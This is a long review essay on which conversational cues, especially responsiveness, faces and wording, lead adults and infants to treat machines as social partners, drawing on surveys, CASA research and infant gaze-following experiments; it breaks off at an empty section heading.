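# Which conversational cues lead people to treat a machine as a social partner

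## What it means to treat a machine as a social partner

People often treat machines in ways they normally reserve for other people or for animals. They name their cars, and some ask chatbots for romantic advice. Most of them know that they are dealing with a machine. Researchers in psychology, communication and robotics have been asking for more than thirty years which features of a machine prompt this behaviour.

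Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet formula. The new formula works, so she types "thank you" and closes the window, even though she doesn't believe the chatbot can be pleased.

Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice*, a poll of 2,189 British adults from July 2025, found that 67% of those who use AI tools "always" or "sometimes" say "please", "thank you" and the like to them. In the same poll, 64% of all adults disagreed that AI is capable of feeling emotion. The first figure covers only AI users, so the two don't give the exact share of people who do both, but the polite users probably did not all come from the remaining 36%.

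Estimates of how common it is to be polite to AI vary widely. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* put the share of American users who are polite to it at 67%, whereas a YouGov survey described in Khaleej Times' *'Please, ChatGPT'* found that 32.3% of Americans say "please" or "thank you" to it always or often. Records of real conversations give lower figures. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to sort 249,834 conversations with the chatbot Claude by the user's tone. It labelled 5.6% polite, 0.4% deferential and 81.5% blunt. Survey respondents may still be answering truthfully, since someone who thanks a chatbot once a week can say "sometimes" and be blunt in nearly every conversation.

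People's politeness to a machine may be a tactic or a habit. In Ipsos' survey, 36% of respondents said they think politeness makes a helpful answer more likely, and for them "please" may be a tactic. "Thank you" is harder to explain that way. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024), an analysis of chat logs, found that thanks typically come in the user's last message, when there is no further answer to improve. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, read such remarks as habits carried over from talk between people. In their sample of publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, the share of requests with some marker of politeness fell from 16.2% in 2023 to 10.9% in 2025. Users may have been losing the habit, or different people may have started using ChatGPT; the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

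### What people do, feel and believe

The woman's thank-you is a social response, meaning behaviour towards a machine that normally belongs to dealings with people or animals. Researchers use "social presence" for the reported feeling of being with another being during an interaction, and "social attribution" for the judgement that a machine has a mind, intentions, feelings or a personality. Her thank-you doesn't show whether she had that feeling or made that judgement. People who write about machines "seeming human" tend to treat all three as the same thing, which causes many disputes in the field.

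Her case is a social response with very little attribution, and presence can also occur without much of it. *Are artificial agents perceived similarly to humans?*, a 2025 review of research on computer-controlled characters and robots, notes that people can feel they are "with" such a character while denying that it can feel anything. They more readily accept that it makes choices, recognises others or remembers things. People can therefore attribute some mental capacities to a machine and not others, so someone who says "it remembers me" may not believe that it would mind if they left.

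Attribution is also easy to produce without any social response. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, recall a classic 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which people saw intentions in simple shapes moving on a screen. The viewers had nobody to thank or answer, and only watched and then described what the shapes were trying to do.

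The presence people report can also change without a change in their behaviour. In several studies, researchers told some participants that a human controlled the character on their screen and told others that a computer did. According to *Are artificial agents perceived similarly to humans?*, two meta-analyses of such studies found that belief in a human controller raised reported presence but made no difference to how people behaved. Whether the belief appears to matter therefore depends on whether researchers measure reported presence or behaviour.

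### Cues and contingency

A social cue is a feature of a machine's behaviour, wording, voice or appearance that can prompt a social response. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, insist on distinguishing a machine's features from what people make of them, because the word "anthropomorphic" is used for both. They call designed resemblance to humans "humanlikeness" and keep "anthropomorphism" for attributing human characteristics to something that is not human. A designer can give a robot a face without anyone attributing a mind to it, and people may attribute moods to a plain box that was not designed to suggest them.

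The same cue can lead two people to treat a machine's behavior as social but interpret it differently. Phillips and de Visser imagine that a robot with eyes backs away when a person approaches. One onlooker thinks the robot is frightened, while another thinks it is politely making room.

Contingency is the degree to which one party's actions depend on what the other has just done. A lamp that flashes every ten seconds, whatever the person in the room does, has none. A lamp that flashes whenever she speaks has a lot, and one that flashes after about half of her remarks falls in between. Contingency is a useful test case because the lamp doesn't have to look or sound human, and an experimenter can vary how it responds without changing its appearance.

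The cues that researchers have studied most fall into six groups.

| Cue | What can vary | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsiveness | How far the machine's actions depend on the person's | A reply that takes up a detail of the last message, against a stock reply |
| Timing | Delays, pauses, the rhythm of turns | An answer after one second, against one after thirty |
| Wording | First-person speech, courtesy, emotional language | "I apologize for the confusion", against "Output corrected" |
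| Voice | Human or mechanical sound, pitch, speed, loudness | A warm recorded voice, against a flat synthetic one |
| Face and body | Eyes, gaze, gesture, shape, movement | A robot that turns its head towards the door |
| Need for care | Signs that the machine depends on its user | A virtual pet that weakens unless its owner feeds it |

The groups partly overlap. A reply can be prompt but off topic, or thoughtful but a day late, yet in ordinary talk promptness and relevance usually come together. Wording alone includes many cues. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, distinguished 17 kinds of humanlike behaviour in ChatGPT's replies, including apologies ("I apologize for the confusion"), cheerfulness ("Glad you enjoyed it!") and remarks about its own thinking.

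Which of these should be strongest? Lombard and Xu propose a ranking. They call a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and a humanlike or animal-like shape "primary" cues, each of them enough to evoke a sense of a social being. Language, movement, size and a machine-sounding voice are "secondary", because their effect depends on the details. (A bottle labelled "drink me", they suggest, may get more of a social reaction than one labelled "drink it".)

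The ranking does not fit the chatbot example well. The woman with the spreadsheet thanked the chatbot even though it was only text on a screen, with no face, gaze, gesture, voice or body. Lombard and Xu could explain this by responsiveness, which they also hold should be enough by itself. But they treat responsiveness as something people infer from a group of cues, so it appears on neither list. They concede that there is too little evidence for a full hierarchy.

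### Two explanations

The older explanation is that people respond socially to machines because they cannot easily help it. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass argued that people treat computers and television as they treat real people and places because the human brain has not evolved fast enough to take in modern media. For most of human history, anything that talked was a person. In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Nass and Moon called the process mindless because people apply social rules and expectations to a computer without considering whether they fit. The thesis is called "computers as social actors", or CASA, after a series of experiments in which people followed social rules, such as politeness, with computers they did not believe were people.

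On this account, the cues that matter are those most closely tied to people in everyday life. Nass's list, as Lombard and Xu report it, included language, voice, a face, shows of emotion, interactivity and the filling of a social role. Nearly everyone should respond to such cues. Knowing how the machine works should make little difference, and Nass and Moon saw no evidence that computer experts were immune.

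This account holds that a machine must show "enough" cues to trigger the automatic response, but it doesn't specify how many, so we can judge whether there were enough only by whether people responded. Some findings also fit poorly with the idea that the response is purely automatic. Certain participants laughed when a robot greeted them, which suggests that they noticed something odd about the situation, and more analytical people reacted less to a computer's flattery than intuitive people did.

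The other explanation starts from the person. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed three factors to explain why anthropomorphism varies so much.

The first factor is knowledge about humans. Everyone has a lot of it, partly from being a person and partly from watching others, and uses it to make sense of things whose inner workings are hidden. Humanlike features bring that knowledge to mind. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* explains that, according to the theory, eyes or a voice on an object can be enough. The theory therefore predicts that faces, voices and humanlike wording will raise attribution. It also predicts more attribution from children, who have less other knowledge to draw on when they try to explain a machine.

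Another factor is the wish to understand and predict, which psychologists call effectance motivation. Treating an unreliable printer as if it had intentions gives its owner a way to think about what it will do next. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, a later chapter on this factor, calls the desire for predictability and understanding a major determinant of anthropomorphism. A machine that responds the same way every time leaves nothing to explain, so on this factor alone, people should anthropomorphize an erratic machine more than a reliable one, especially if they badly need to control it.

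The last factor is the wish for company. People who lack social connection should attribute more human qualities to machines, and with less prompting. *Social Connection Modulates Perceptions of Animacy* tested something close to this with images that blended dolls' faces into human ones. People who felt socially disconnected judged a face to be alive when it had fewer definitely human features than other people required. Everyone saw the same images, so the effect of the cue depended partly on the viewer.

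The two explanations conflict less than they seem to, since CASA mainly concerns how people behave toward machines, while the three-factor account mainly concerns what people attribute to them. A lonely user might attribute feelings to a chatbot, while a contented one thanks it out of habit. The explanations do conflict over individual differences, because if social responses are automatic, loneliness and expertise should have little effect on them. Lombard and Xu try to reconcile the accounts by proposing that strong and plentiful cues produce mindless responses, while weak cues leave room for deliberate anthropomorphism, as when a driver names a car. Their proposal is at least testable, but they allow so many exceptions for personality and setting that it would be hard to refute cleanly.

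### How an experiment isolates a cue

To test whether a cue has an effect, an experimenter must randomly assign people to two groups whose machines differ only in that cue. This is fairly simple with wording, since the experimenter can change "it" to "me" on a bottle's label without changing the bottle.

The effect of responsiveness is harder to isolate. Suppose a small robot beeps whenever a participant speaks, and she beeps back at it. Comparing it with a silent robot wouldn't show whether its responsiveness matters, because the silent robot neither responds to her nor makes any noise, and people may beep back at anything that beeps.

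A yoked control separates the effect of a robot's responsiveness from the effect of the amount of noise it makes. The second group gets the same events as the first, but unrelated to their own behaviour. If the first participant's robot beeped 40 times in five minutes, the experimenter records when each beep came and plays the same 40 beeps, at the same moments, to a second participant, whatever she says. If people in the responsive group beep back more often, the amount of noise cannot be the reason. However, a robot that beeps across someone's sentences may strike her as broken or rude, so some of the difference could come from irritation with the control robot. A third group with a silent robot helps to check for that.

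Experimenters can also hold every cue constant and vary what people believe. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) gave all participants the same interaction with a computer, but told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. Any difference between the groups must come from the instructions.

Such designs depend on people believing what the experimenter tells them. *Are artificial agents perceived similarly to humans?* notes that 19 of the 20 studies in one recent meta-analysis used a deceptive cover story, and that researchers in the field rarely check properly whether participants believed theirs. This matters a great deal for CASA, because the automatic account seems to be supported when people behave the same way towards a "human-controlled" character and a computer-controlled one. But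 if most of the people who were told they were facing a human didn't believe it, nearly everyone in both groups thought they were facing a computer, and similar behaviour would be expected anyway.

Once there is a difference, the next thing to ask is how big it is. An effect size expresses this in a form that allows comparison between studies. The commonest version, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals within a group vary. Say that people rate the robot's warmth from 1 to 7. The responsive group averages 4.6, the yoked group averages 4.0, and the standard deviation in both is 1.5:

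*d* = (4.6 − 4.0) / 1.5 = 0.4

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.4 means that a randomly chosen person from the responsive group would give a higher rating than one from the yoked group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the cue had no effect. The two groups' ratings would therefore overlap a lot. An 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.4 requires roughly 100 people in each group, which is more than many laboratories recruit. A *d* of 0.2 requires nearly 400 in each group.

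The effects of humanlike cues are likely to be small. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026), which covers work on humanlike chatbots, describes a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein of experiments on such cues in text-based chatbots. On average, the cues had a small positive effect on users' social responses, which in that analysis included attitudes and trust as well as behaviour. The effect varied with the type of cue and the structure of the conversation.

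Researchers repeat experiments because a single result can mislead. A direct replication follows the original procedure as closely as possible with new participants, to check whether the result was real. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different method, to check whether it holds beyond one set-up. Research on loneliness and anthropomorphism includes both kinds. *Creating Social Connection Through Inferential Reproduction* found more anthropomorphism among chronically lonely people, and then again among people whom the experimenters had made to feel lonely. The later studies are conceptual replications of the first because they used a different method. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* directly replicated the link with loneliness in a larger sample of 178 people, and also found that reminding people of a close, supportive relationship made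 them anthropomorphise less.

A careful, large direct replication that finds no effect casts serious doubt on the original result, but when a conceptual replication finds no effect, defenders of the original can always argue that the new method tested the idea poorly. With machines, even an experimenter who copies the old procedure exactly can give people a different experience, because a desktop computer that seemed novel to a student in 1996 seems outdated to a student now.

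## How infants recognise something that responds to them

Infants are useful for studying this question because they know so little about machines. An adult who thanks a chatbot may be repeating a habit from conversations with people, or doing what she thinks an experimenter wants. A two-month-old has had little time to form such habits and doesn't understand experiments. If infants treat an object as a social partner just because it responds to them, then responsiveness can have this effect without manners, language or beliefs about computers.

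The developmental psychologist John Watson reported a case of this in 1972. According to Movellan and Watson (2002), in *The Development of Gaze Following as a Bayesian Systems Identification Problem*, two-month-olds learned to kick their legs to set a mobile moving above their cribs. After four days with it they smiled and cooed when the mobile was there. Infants whose mobile moved regardless of what they did showed no such behaviour. (Accounts of the experiment differ on the details. Tauzin and Gergely (2021), in *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors*, say that the infants controlled the toy with their heads.)

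Watson concluded that infants use responsiveness to pick out other people, and that it is a stronger sign for them than eyes or other facial features. As he explained in his *Oral History Interview* (2004) for the Society for Research in Child Development, he thought that an infant's control over something was itself a signal. In his view, a thing becomes important to the infant because it responds, and the infant then smiles and coos at it. Psychologists had assumed that control mattered to infants mainly because of what it controlled, such as an interesting sight. Watson had noticed a similar idea in work on rats, which seemed to treat human hands like other rats if people had handled them early in life.

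A smile at a mobile is ambiguous, because the infant may simply be pleased at having made something happen. *Detection of intermodal proprioceptive visual contingency* (Bahrick and Watson, 1985) cites considerable evidence that two- and three-month-olds detect links between their own kicks, sucking or sounds and the lights, tones or mobiles that an experimenter has connected to them. *Making the World Behave* (2021), a review of more than fifty years of mobile experiments, reports that infants under six months can remember the set-up weeks later if they get periodic reminders. But an infant can learn how a mobile works without treating it as a social partner.

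### Two probabilities

Watson proposed that an infant can tell whether a toy responds to its kicks by tracking two conditional probabilities. The first, P(event | own action), is the share of the infant's actions that are followed by an event. Watson called this a measure of sufficiency because it reflects whether a kick is enough to make the toy beep. The second, P(own action | event), is the share of events that follow one of the infant's actions. He called this a measure of necessity because it reflects whether the toy ever beeps without a kick.

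Suppose an infant kicks 20 times in three minutes and a toy beeps 18 times. Fifteen of the kicks get a beep within one second. Then:

P(beep | kick) = 15 / 20 = 0.75

P(kick | beep) = 15 / 18 = 0.83

Five kicks got no beep, and three beeps came without a kick.

Either conditional probability can be misleading on its own. A toy that beeps almost constantly will beep after every kick, so P(beep | kick) is 1.0 even though the kicks do nothing. P(kick | beep) is low, however, because most of the beeps occur without a kick. A toy that beeps only when kicked, but does so for just one kick in four, has a P(kick | beep) of 1.0 and a P(beep | kick) of 0.25. Watson (1997) argued in *Contingency and Its 2 Indexes Within Conditional-Probability Analysis* that conditional-probability analysis is statistically more powerful than closeness in time, correlation or logical implication, partly because it yields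 two indices.

| What the infant faces | Share of actions followed by an event | Share of events preceded by an action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own legs in a mirror | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The responsive toy | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| A yoked toy | about 0.10 | about 0.11 |

The yoked toy also beeps 18 times, but a different infant's kicks set the timing. Its figures aren't zero because some beeps will follow a kick by chance. The one-second windows after 20 kicks cover at most 20 of the 180 seconds, so about two of the 18 beeps should fall in those windows.

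Perfect contingency, where something moves exactly when the infant does, is a poor sign of another person, because the infant's own leg behaves this way. Other people respond less consistently. A father answers most of his daughter's coos, but he misses some and sometimes speaks first. Watson thought that infants first look for perfect contingency, which teaches them about their own bodies, and switch at around three months to high but imperfect contingency, which leads them to people. He and György Gergely developed the idea in 1999. In *Contingency Is Not Enough* (2013), Beier and Carey describe a preference for high but imperfect contingency from four months onwards.

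Movellan and Watson cite a study by Bigelow in which infants of four to five months responded most to strangers who were about as responsive as their own mothers. They were less interested in strangers who responded less or more than that. The best level of responsiveness therefore seems to depend on what the infant is used to, which would make it hard to name one level that suits everyone.

The claim that infants calculate both probabilities is less well supported. Watson told SRCD that there was "not a great deal of empirical support for it", but that he still considered it a conjecture worth following. It also requires infants to remember their own past actions, which he admitted was a risky assumption. The two probabilities are still a good way to describe what an experimenter has built, whether or not infants calculate them.

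### A robot with no face

Researchers needed a response that was harder to explain as simple pleasure, so they chose gaze following, which means turning to look where another being, or an object treated as one, has turned. Adults do this with people, but they don't look where a swivel chair or a teapot has turned, as Meltzoff, Brooks and colleagues (2010) point out in *"Social" robots are psychological agents for infants*.

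In 1986, Movellan and Watson sat 28 infants, about ten and a half months old, in front of a faceless robot head with an abstract pattern on each side. Small boxes, each with a light and a loudspeaker, stood to its left and right. For half the infants, the robot flashed, made sounds or turned in response to what happened around it. Movellan watched for vocalisations and sudden movements and signalled each one to the computer with a joystick. The robot responded to sounds from anywhere but to sights only in front of one side, so an attentive infant could in principle work out which side was the front. The other infants were yoked controls, each paired with one infant in the responsive group.

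The infants with the responsive robot made 10.33 vocalisations and sudden movements a minute, compared with 1.84 in the yoked group, who looked bored within moments. Some infants with the responsive robot seemed to be testing it. They would make a sound and, if the robot responded, go still and stare at it for about ten seconds before trying again, with shorter pauses over time. One infant laughed and babbled at the robot so loudly that a member of staff came in to see what was wrong.

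After three and a half minutes the robot turned to one side and stayed there. Infants in the responsive group looked the same way on 32% of trials, and those in the yoked group on 18%. This is weaker evidence of gaze following than it seems, because the responsive group also looked at the side boxes more in general, with 61% of looks against 38%. The two measures aren't quite the same, but in both groups the figure for looking the robot's way is roughly half the figure for looking to either side, as one would expect if infants looked left and right at random. Livelier infants would produce the same result without following the robot. The tests were also one-tailed, so they counted only differences in the predicted direction, which makes statistical significance easier to reach. The experiment shows convincingly that infants noticed and enjoyed the robot's responsiveness, but is less convincing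 on whether they followed its turn.

### Face against responsiveness

*Whose gaze will infants follow?*, a 1998 experiment by Johnson, Slaughter and Carey with 83 twelve-month-olds, used a better measure and separated responsiveness from the presence of a face. The object was a lopsided, dog-sized lump covered in brown fake fur. One version had eyes, a nose and rounded ears, and the other had a single hole. For a minute, the object either beeped when the infant made a sound and flashed when the infant moved, or replayed the beeps and flashes that another infant had caused. It then gave a long beep, turned 45 degrees to one side and stayed there for about eight seconds. A fifth group of infants faced an adult stranger, who said things like "um hum" and winked when the object would have beeped and flashed.

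The researchers counted the infant's looks towards the side the object had turned to and subtracted looks towards the other side. An infant who looked around at random would score about zero, however often it looked.

| What the infant faced | Infants | Mean score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsive adult | 15 | 1.62 |
| Responsive object with a face | 13 | 1.54 |
| Responsive object, no face | 20 | 1.35 |
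| Unresponsive object with a face | 13 | 1.18 |
| Unresponsive object, no face | 19 | −0.46 |

The first four scores are all reliably above zero, and the last is not distinguishable from zero. The infants followed a faceless, furry object if it had responded to them, about as much as they followed a person. They didn't follow the same object making the same turn if it had beeped just as much but its beeps were unrelated to what they did.

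The effects of a face and of responsiveness did not simply add together. Responsiveness raised the score of the faceless object by 1.81, and a face raised the score of the unresponsive object by 1.64. Had the effects added together, the object with both would have scored 2.99, almost twice its actual score of 1.54. Either cue seems to have been enough, with little gained from adding the other. About 1.5 may also be the highest score twelve-month-olds reach in this situation, since the real person did no better. The statistical evidence for this pattern is thin, because the interaction between the two cues narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* just under 0.08).

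The experiment also can't separate the effect of the object responding to the infants from the effect of their seeing it respond to someone else. Before each session an assistant greeted the object, asked how it was and waved goodbye. In the responsive conditions the object turned to her, beeped and flashed, while in the unresponsive ones it ignored her.

In *Automated Gaze-Contingent Objects Elicit Orientation Following in 8-Month-Old Infants* (2011), Deligianni, Senju and colleagues used abstract objects on a screen instead of people. Thirty-six infants watched the objects while an eye tracker followed their gaze. For half of the infants, the central object wriggled and made a sound a fraction of a second after they looked at it. The other half saw a recording of the movements and sounds that a matched infant had triggered. Occasionally the central object turned towards one of two others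 in the lower corners.

Infants in the responsive group looked more at the object that the central one had turned towards on all three measures, with effect sizes (Cohen's *d*, compared with looking equally at both objects) between 0.9 and 1.1. In the playback group the effects were 0.16 or less. The differences between the groups were smaller, at around 0.6 for how often and how long the infants looked at the right object, and 0.45 for their first look, which was not quite significant. Boredom doesn't explain the difference, because both groups spent about 55% of the time looking at the central object while it turned.

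This is the cleanest evidence that being responded to is enough to produce gaze following. It is also slightly at odds with the preference for imperfect contingency. Apart from its turns, the object moved only when the infant was looking at it, so P(own action | event) was 1.0 by design, yet the infants still treated it socially. Perhaps the small random delays, or the lack of response to very brief looks, made the contingency imperfect enough.

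### Replies that are partly predictable

The contingency discussed so far concerns timing, but a conversation partner also has to say something relevant. People would not mistake an echo for a conversation, even though it is perfectly timed and closely related to what they have just said.

Tauzin and Gergely built this into animations for infants of about ten months. Two drop-shaped figures, one blue and one yellow, sat at opposite corners of a screen and took turns to emit sequences of three sounds. They never moved, and the timing of their turns was the same throughout. Only the relation between one sequence and the next changed:

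- In the identical exchange, the sequence A–B–C got the reply A–B–C.
- In the partly predictable exchange, A–B–C might get A–D–E or A–B–E. The first sound always came back, the middle one did so half the time, and the last never did.
- In the random exchange, A–B–C got D–E–F, and then G–H–I.

One of the figures then appeared alone between two objects and turned towards one of them. Infants who had watched the partly predictable exchange looked longer at that object than at the other, but those who had watched identical or random exchanges did not. Each group had 48 infants, a good size for this field. The researchers scored looking at the indicated object on a scale that corrects for where infants looked before any turn. The score was 0.060 after partly predictable exchanges, 0.013 after identical ones and 0.023 after random ones.

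They describe the result as an inverted U, with a peak somewhere between complete predictability and none. The three data points fit that description, but they can't show where the peak is or how wide it is. They collected new data only for the random group and took the identical and partly predictable groups from their earlier experiment, *Variability of signal sequences in turn-taking exchanges* (2019).

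Variety in the sounds seems to have mattered only as part of an exchange. In the 2019 experiment, infants did not follow a figure that had produced varied sounds alone, with no partner. The three groups also spent similar amounts of time looking at the figure itself during the test. Both results count against the explanation that the infants just found the partly predictable sounds more interesting. That explanation is worth testing because, as Tauzin and Gergely acknowledge, infants generally look longest at moderately predictable events, even nonsocial ones.

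### Watching is different from taking part

The infants who saw the drop-shaped figures could only watch them, with no control over anything on the screen. Beier and Carey concluded that watching a contingent exchange does not work in the same way as taking part in one.

The object was another faceless box with brown fur. Infants of 12 and 13 months, 25 in each condition, watched a man interact with it for a minute before it turned. The object gave the same series of beeps with the same timing in every contingent condition, but the man behaved differently. In one, he chatted to the object and smiled. In another, he clapped his hands at it playfully, as adults do with babies. In a third, he knocked two sticks together with a blank expression, looking at his hands. In the control condition, he sat silently while the object beeped.

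The infants followed the object after the conversation, and a second group did the same. They did not follow it after the sticks. The researchers thought the man might have looked uninterested in the object and the infants had copied him, so they repeated the stick condition with the man staring at the object throughout. The infants still didn't follow it. The data from each stick condition were about five times as probable if there was no difference from the silent condition as if there was one, so they are evidence of no difference, not just a failure to find one.

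The hand-clapping result is less certain. Infants appeared to follow the object when the researchers measured total looking time, but not when they counted looks or considered only the first look. Clapping may be a weaker version of conversation, or it may have had no effect.

Beier and Carey infer that infants have two separate ways of detecting an agent. Contingency is enough when something responds to the infant directly, but when it responds to someone else, the exchange also has to look social. Their results fit this account, but they did not test an object that responded to the infants themselves, so the argument relies on comparisons with other people's experiments. Those experiments sometimes mixed the two kinds of experience, as the greeting in the 1998 experiment shows.

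The drop-shaped figures also complicate matters, because infants followed one after the right kind of exchange even though the figures had no smiles, no words and no human near them. In both laboratories, good timing alone failed. It worked when combined with a friendly human manner in one and with partly repeated sounds in the other. An experiment in which an unsmiling man knocks out rhythms and the box partly repeats them would help to show whether the friendly manner and the partial repetition work in the same way.

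Meltzoff and colleagues tested the effect of watching a more humanlike machine, a 50-centimetre metallic robot with arms, a head and two black camera rims where eyes would be. Sixty-four 18-month-olds each saw one of four scenes, with 16 infants in each group. In the social scene, an adult and the robot played together. When she asked where its tummy was, it touched its torso, and when she raised an arm, it did the same. Later she copied its movements. In another scene, the robot made the same movements while she sat still. In the mismatched scene, both moved, but she went through her part in reverse order. In the last scene, she talked and gestured to the robot, which did nothing.

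She then left, and the robot turned its head towards one of two toys. Of the 16 infants who had seen the social scene, 13 looked at that toy on at least one of four trials. Only 3 of the 16 who had seen the scene with the motionless robot did so.

That difference is large, but a robot that never moves differs from a sociable one in many ways. A better test of contingency is to compare the social scene with the two in which the robot moved identically. After the social scene, 13 of 16 infants followed the robot, compared with 7 of 16 when the adult sat still and 9 of 16 when the two were out of step. With groups this small, a gap as large as 13 against 7 would occur by chance about 7 times in 100, and 13 against 9 about 25 times in 100. A finer score, which subtracted looks at the wrong toy, was above zero only after the social scene and declined across the other three. The results are in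 the expected direction, but they don't establish how much of the effect came from the interaction and how much from the robot's having moved.

A humanlike body isn't always enough to make infants follow a robot's gaze. A face alone was enough in the 1998 experiment, perhaps because the furry object also beeped and flashed, while the robot that so few infants followed had stood inert as an adult talked to it. Meltzoff and colleagues suggest that infants may have taken its silence as evidence that it couldn't see. The infants in the robot study also had six months' more experience, which may matter. In *The understanding of congruent and incongruent referential gaze in 17-month-old infants*, 32 infants watched videos of a person and a humanoid robot acting on an object, and the person's gaze guided their attention to it more than the robot's did. The twelve-month-olds followed the person and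 the furry object almost equally, but this may not last as infants get older, or may depend on the object responding first.

### What does the infant infer?

Researchers agree that infants respond socially to some objects that respond to them, but disagree about why. Gaze following alone can't settle the question, because infants don't report what they feel or believe.

Johnson, Slaughter and Carey think the infant takes the object for an intentional agent, something with a mind that can be directed at things. Their main argument is that the object the infants ignored had the same shape, fur and movement as the ones they followed. Infants would have followed all of them if they were reacting by reflex to anything that swivels, or if they had extended a habit of looking where heads turn to other turning objects. Johnson and colleagues concede that infants might have learned a category of "things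 that respond" without attributing minds to them. They prefer their own account because it explains why such a category would be useful.

Gergely and his colleague Gergely Csibra prefer the narrower idea that the infant recognises a communicative partner. Infants can tell from eye contact and baby talk, and perhaps from turn-taking, that someone is addressing them. Deligianni and colleagues write of an "illusion of being addressed". On this view, infants look where the object turns because they expect to be shown something, and they needn't think that the object has goals or desires.

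The obvious difficulty is that infants also follow objects that have only ever interacted with someone else. Supporters reply that infants can recognise communication between others. In *Communicative mind-reading in preverbal infants*, 13-month-olds watched an agent with a mistaken belief about its ball's location exchange sounds with a partner that knew where the ball was. When the agent then searched in the old place, the infants seemed surprised if the sounds had been varied, but not if they had been identical. *Infants' Expectations About the Kinds of Distal Effects Communicative Actions Can Induce* (Tauzin, Körtvélyesi and colleagues, 2025) reports that infants of the same age looked longer when a communicative signal seemed to turn a group of balls into cubes than when a non-communicative one did (13.5 seconds against 9.6). When the balls merely lined up in neat rows, the infants looked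 longer after the non-communicative signal. The researchers take this to mean that infants expect messages to change what others do, not what they are made of. That is a lot to conclude from 20 infants in each experiment, but a simple liking for responsive things would not predict these results.

Movellan and Watson suggest that infants group things by how they respond, which doesn't require infants to understand minds or messages. These groups might be impossible to put into words. One might include some people, some animals and a few toys, but exclude other people. When a new robot responds like the members of a group, the infant treats it as it has learned to treat them, including by looking where it turns.

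Work in robotics gives this account some support. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* (Silverstein, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes how the roboticist Nagai and colleagues taught a robot to follow gaze using only social reinforcement. The robot had no understanding of other minds, so a system can learn to follow gaze without it, though infants may still have such understanding.

Beier and Carey point out a gap in the case for the richer view. In some experiments, infants treated a responsive object's movements as aimed at a goal, which suggests that they saw it as a full agent, but these infants had watched the object respond to someone else. If watching and taking part involve different mechanisms, the results are weak evidence of how infants see an object that has responded to them.

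Another test could be adapted from work with people. Meltzoff and colleagues note that infants of 12 to 18 months stop following a person's gaze when a screen or blindfold blocks that person's view. If infants also stopped following a responsive lump of fur when a screen stood between it and the target, that would be strong evidence that they thought it could see. If they kept following it, a learned pattern would be more likely. Without such a test, the first-hand experiments don't seem to fully support the intentional-agent view. The dispute matters less to someone designing a machine, because on all three accounts responsiveness changes what infants do.

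### Small samples and few laboratories

The basic result has held up fairly well. Beier and Carey twice reproduced the finding that infants follow a faceless object after it has conversed with a person, but not after it has beeped beside a silent one. Tauzin and Gergely list several other follow-up studies that agree with the original experiments. Most of the failures involve extensions, such as the wooden sticks, or particular ways of scoring, such as the hand claps.

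However, many of these experiments used small groups. An experiment with 18 infants in each of two independent groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if Cohen's *d* is nearly 1. With 25 infants in each group, *d* must be about 0.8. Effects that large are rare in psychology, and small experiments with significant results tend to overestimate the effect. Researchers can also score an infant's looking in several reasonable ways, and their choice sometimes changes the result. The 1998 experiment counted any look to the correct side of the midline, even if the infant never found the target. Meltzoff and colleagues criticised a later study by Johnson for using the same rule, and required a look at the toy itself.

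The researchers overlap as well. Watson advised or worked with several of the others, Gergely is an author of the screen-object experiment and of all the work on partly predictable sounds, and Carey is an author of both the 1998 experiment and the one with the sticks. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and Carey revised a common reading of her earlier paper in the later one. But a large experiment by people with no stake in any of the theories would be more useful than another small one. It would also be useful to know how long the effect lasts, since most of these infants spent only a few minutes with the object, while some toddlers have spent months with a robot in their classroom.

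### What adults made of the same objects

In *The Attribution of Intentionality to Novel Objects*, Johnson studied adults, who can be asked what they saw. She showed the furry object to 53 college students in 1997. She didn't expect them to babble at it, so in the responsive conditions an accomplice talked to it instead. The students then described what had happened, and Johnson counted how many used mental terms, such as "looking around" or "wanted to talk", for the object.

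When the object was responsive and had a face, 67% of the students used mental language about it. The figure was 83% for the unresponsive object with a face, 77% for the responsive one without a face, and 6%, or one student out of 16, for the object with neither. The adults used mental language about the same three versions that infants had followed, and a single cue again worked as well as both.

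Beier and Carey repeated this with 89 adults and an object that looked even less like an animal, made of bright green modelling material. After watching it in a conversation, 11 of 19 people described it in mental terms. When the experimenter talked to it and got no response, 6 of 20 did. So did 3 of 16 when it beeped beside a silent person, 2 of 17 when it responded to the sticks, and 2 of 17 when it took turns with a tower of foam tubes and Christmas lights. Its timing was as good with the sticks and the lights as in the conversation, so for adults, as for infants, timing alone was not enough when they only watched the exchange.

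None of these people can have believed that a green lump was alive. Johnson proposes that adults keep the mechanism infants have, and that it goes on classifying things as agents whatever the adult knows. Adults therefore find it easier to say "It was looking at the lights" than to give a mechanical description. Nass and Moon proposed a similar automatic response to computers, but the one Johnson proposes starts in infancy and doesn't depend on habits learned from people.

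The other explanation is that the adults saw an experimenter chat to a lump and guessed that they were supposed to play along by treating it as a character. Beier and Carey think this unlikely, because fewer adults used mental terms when the lump stayed silent, even though the experimenter chatted just as warmly. But people might well stop pretending when the lump never answers. The difference between 11 of 19 and 6 of 20 is also modest, and was significant only on a one-tailed test. Beier and Carey suggest measuring a response that happens too fast for adults to decide whether to play along, such as a reflexive shift of attention when the object turns.

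## Experiments on computers as social actors, and their replications

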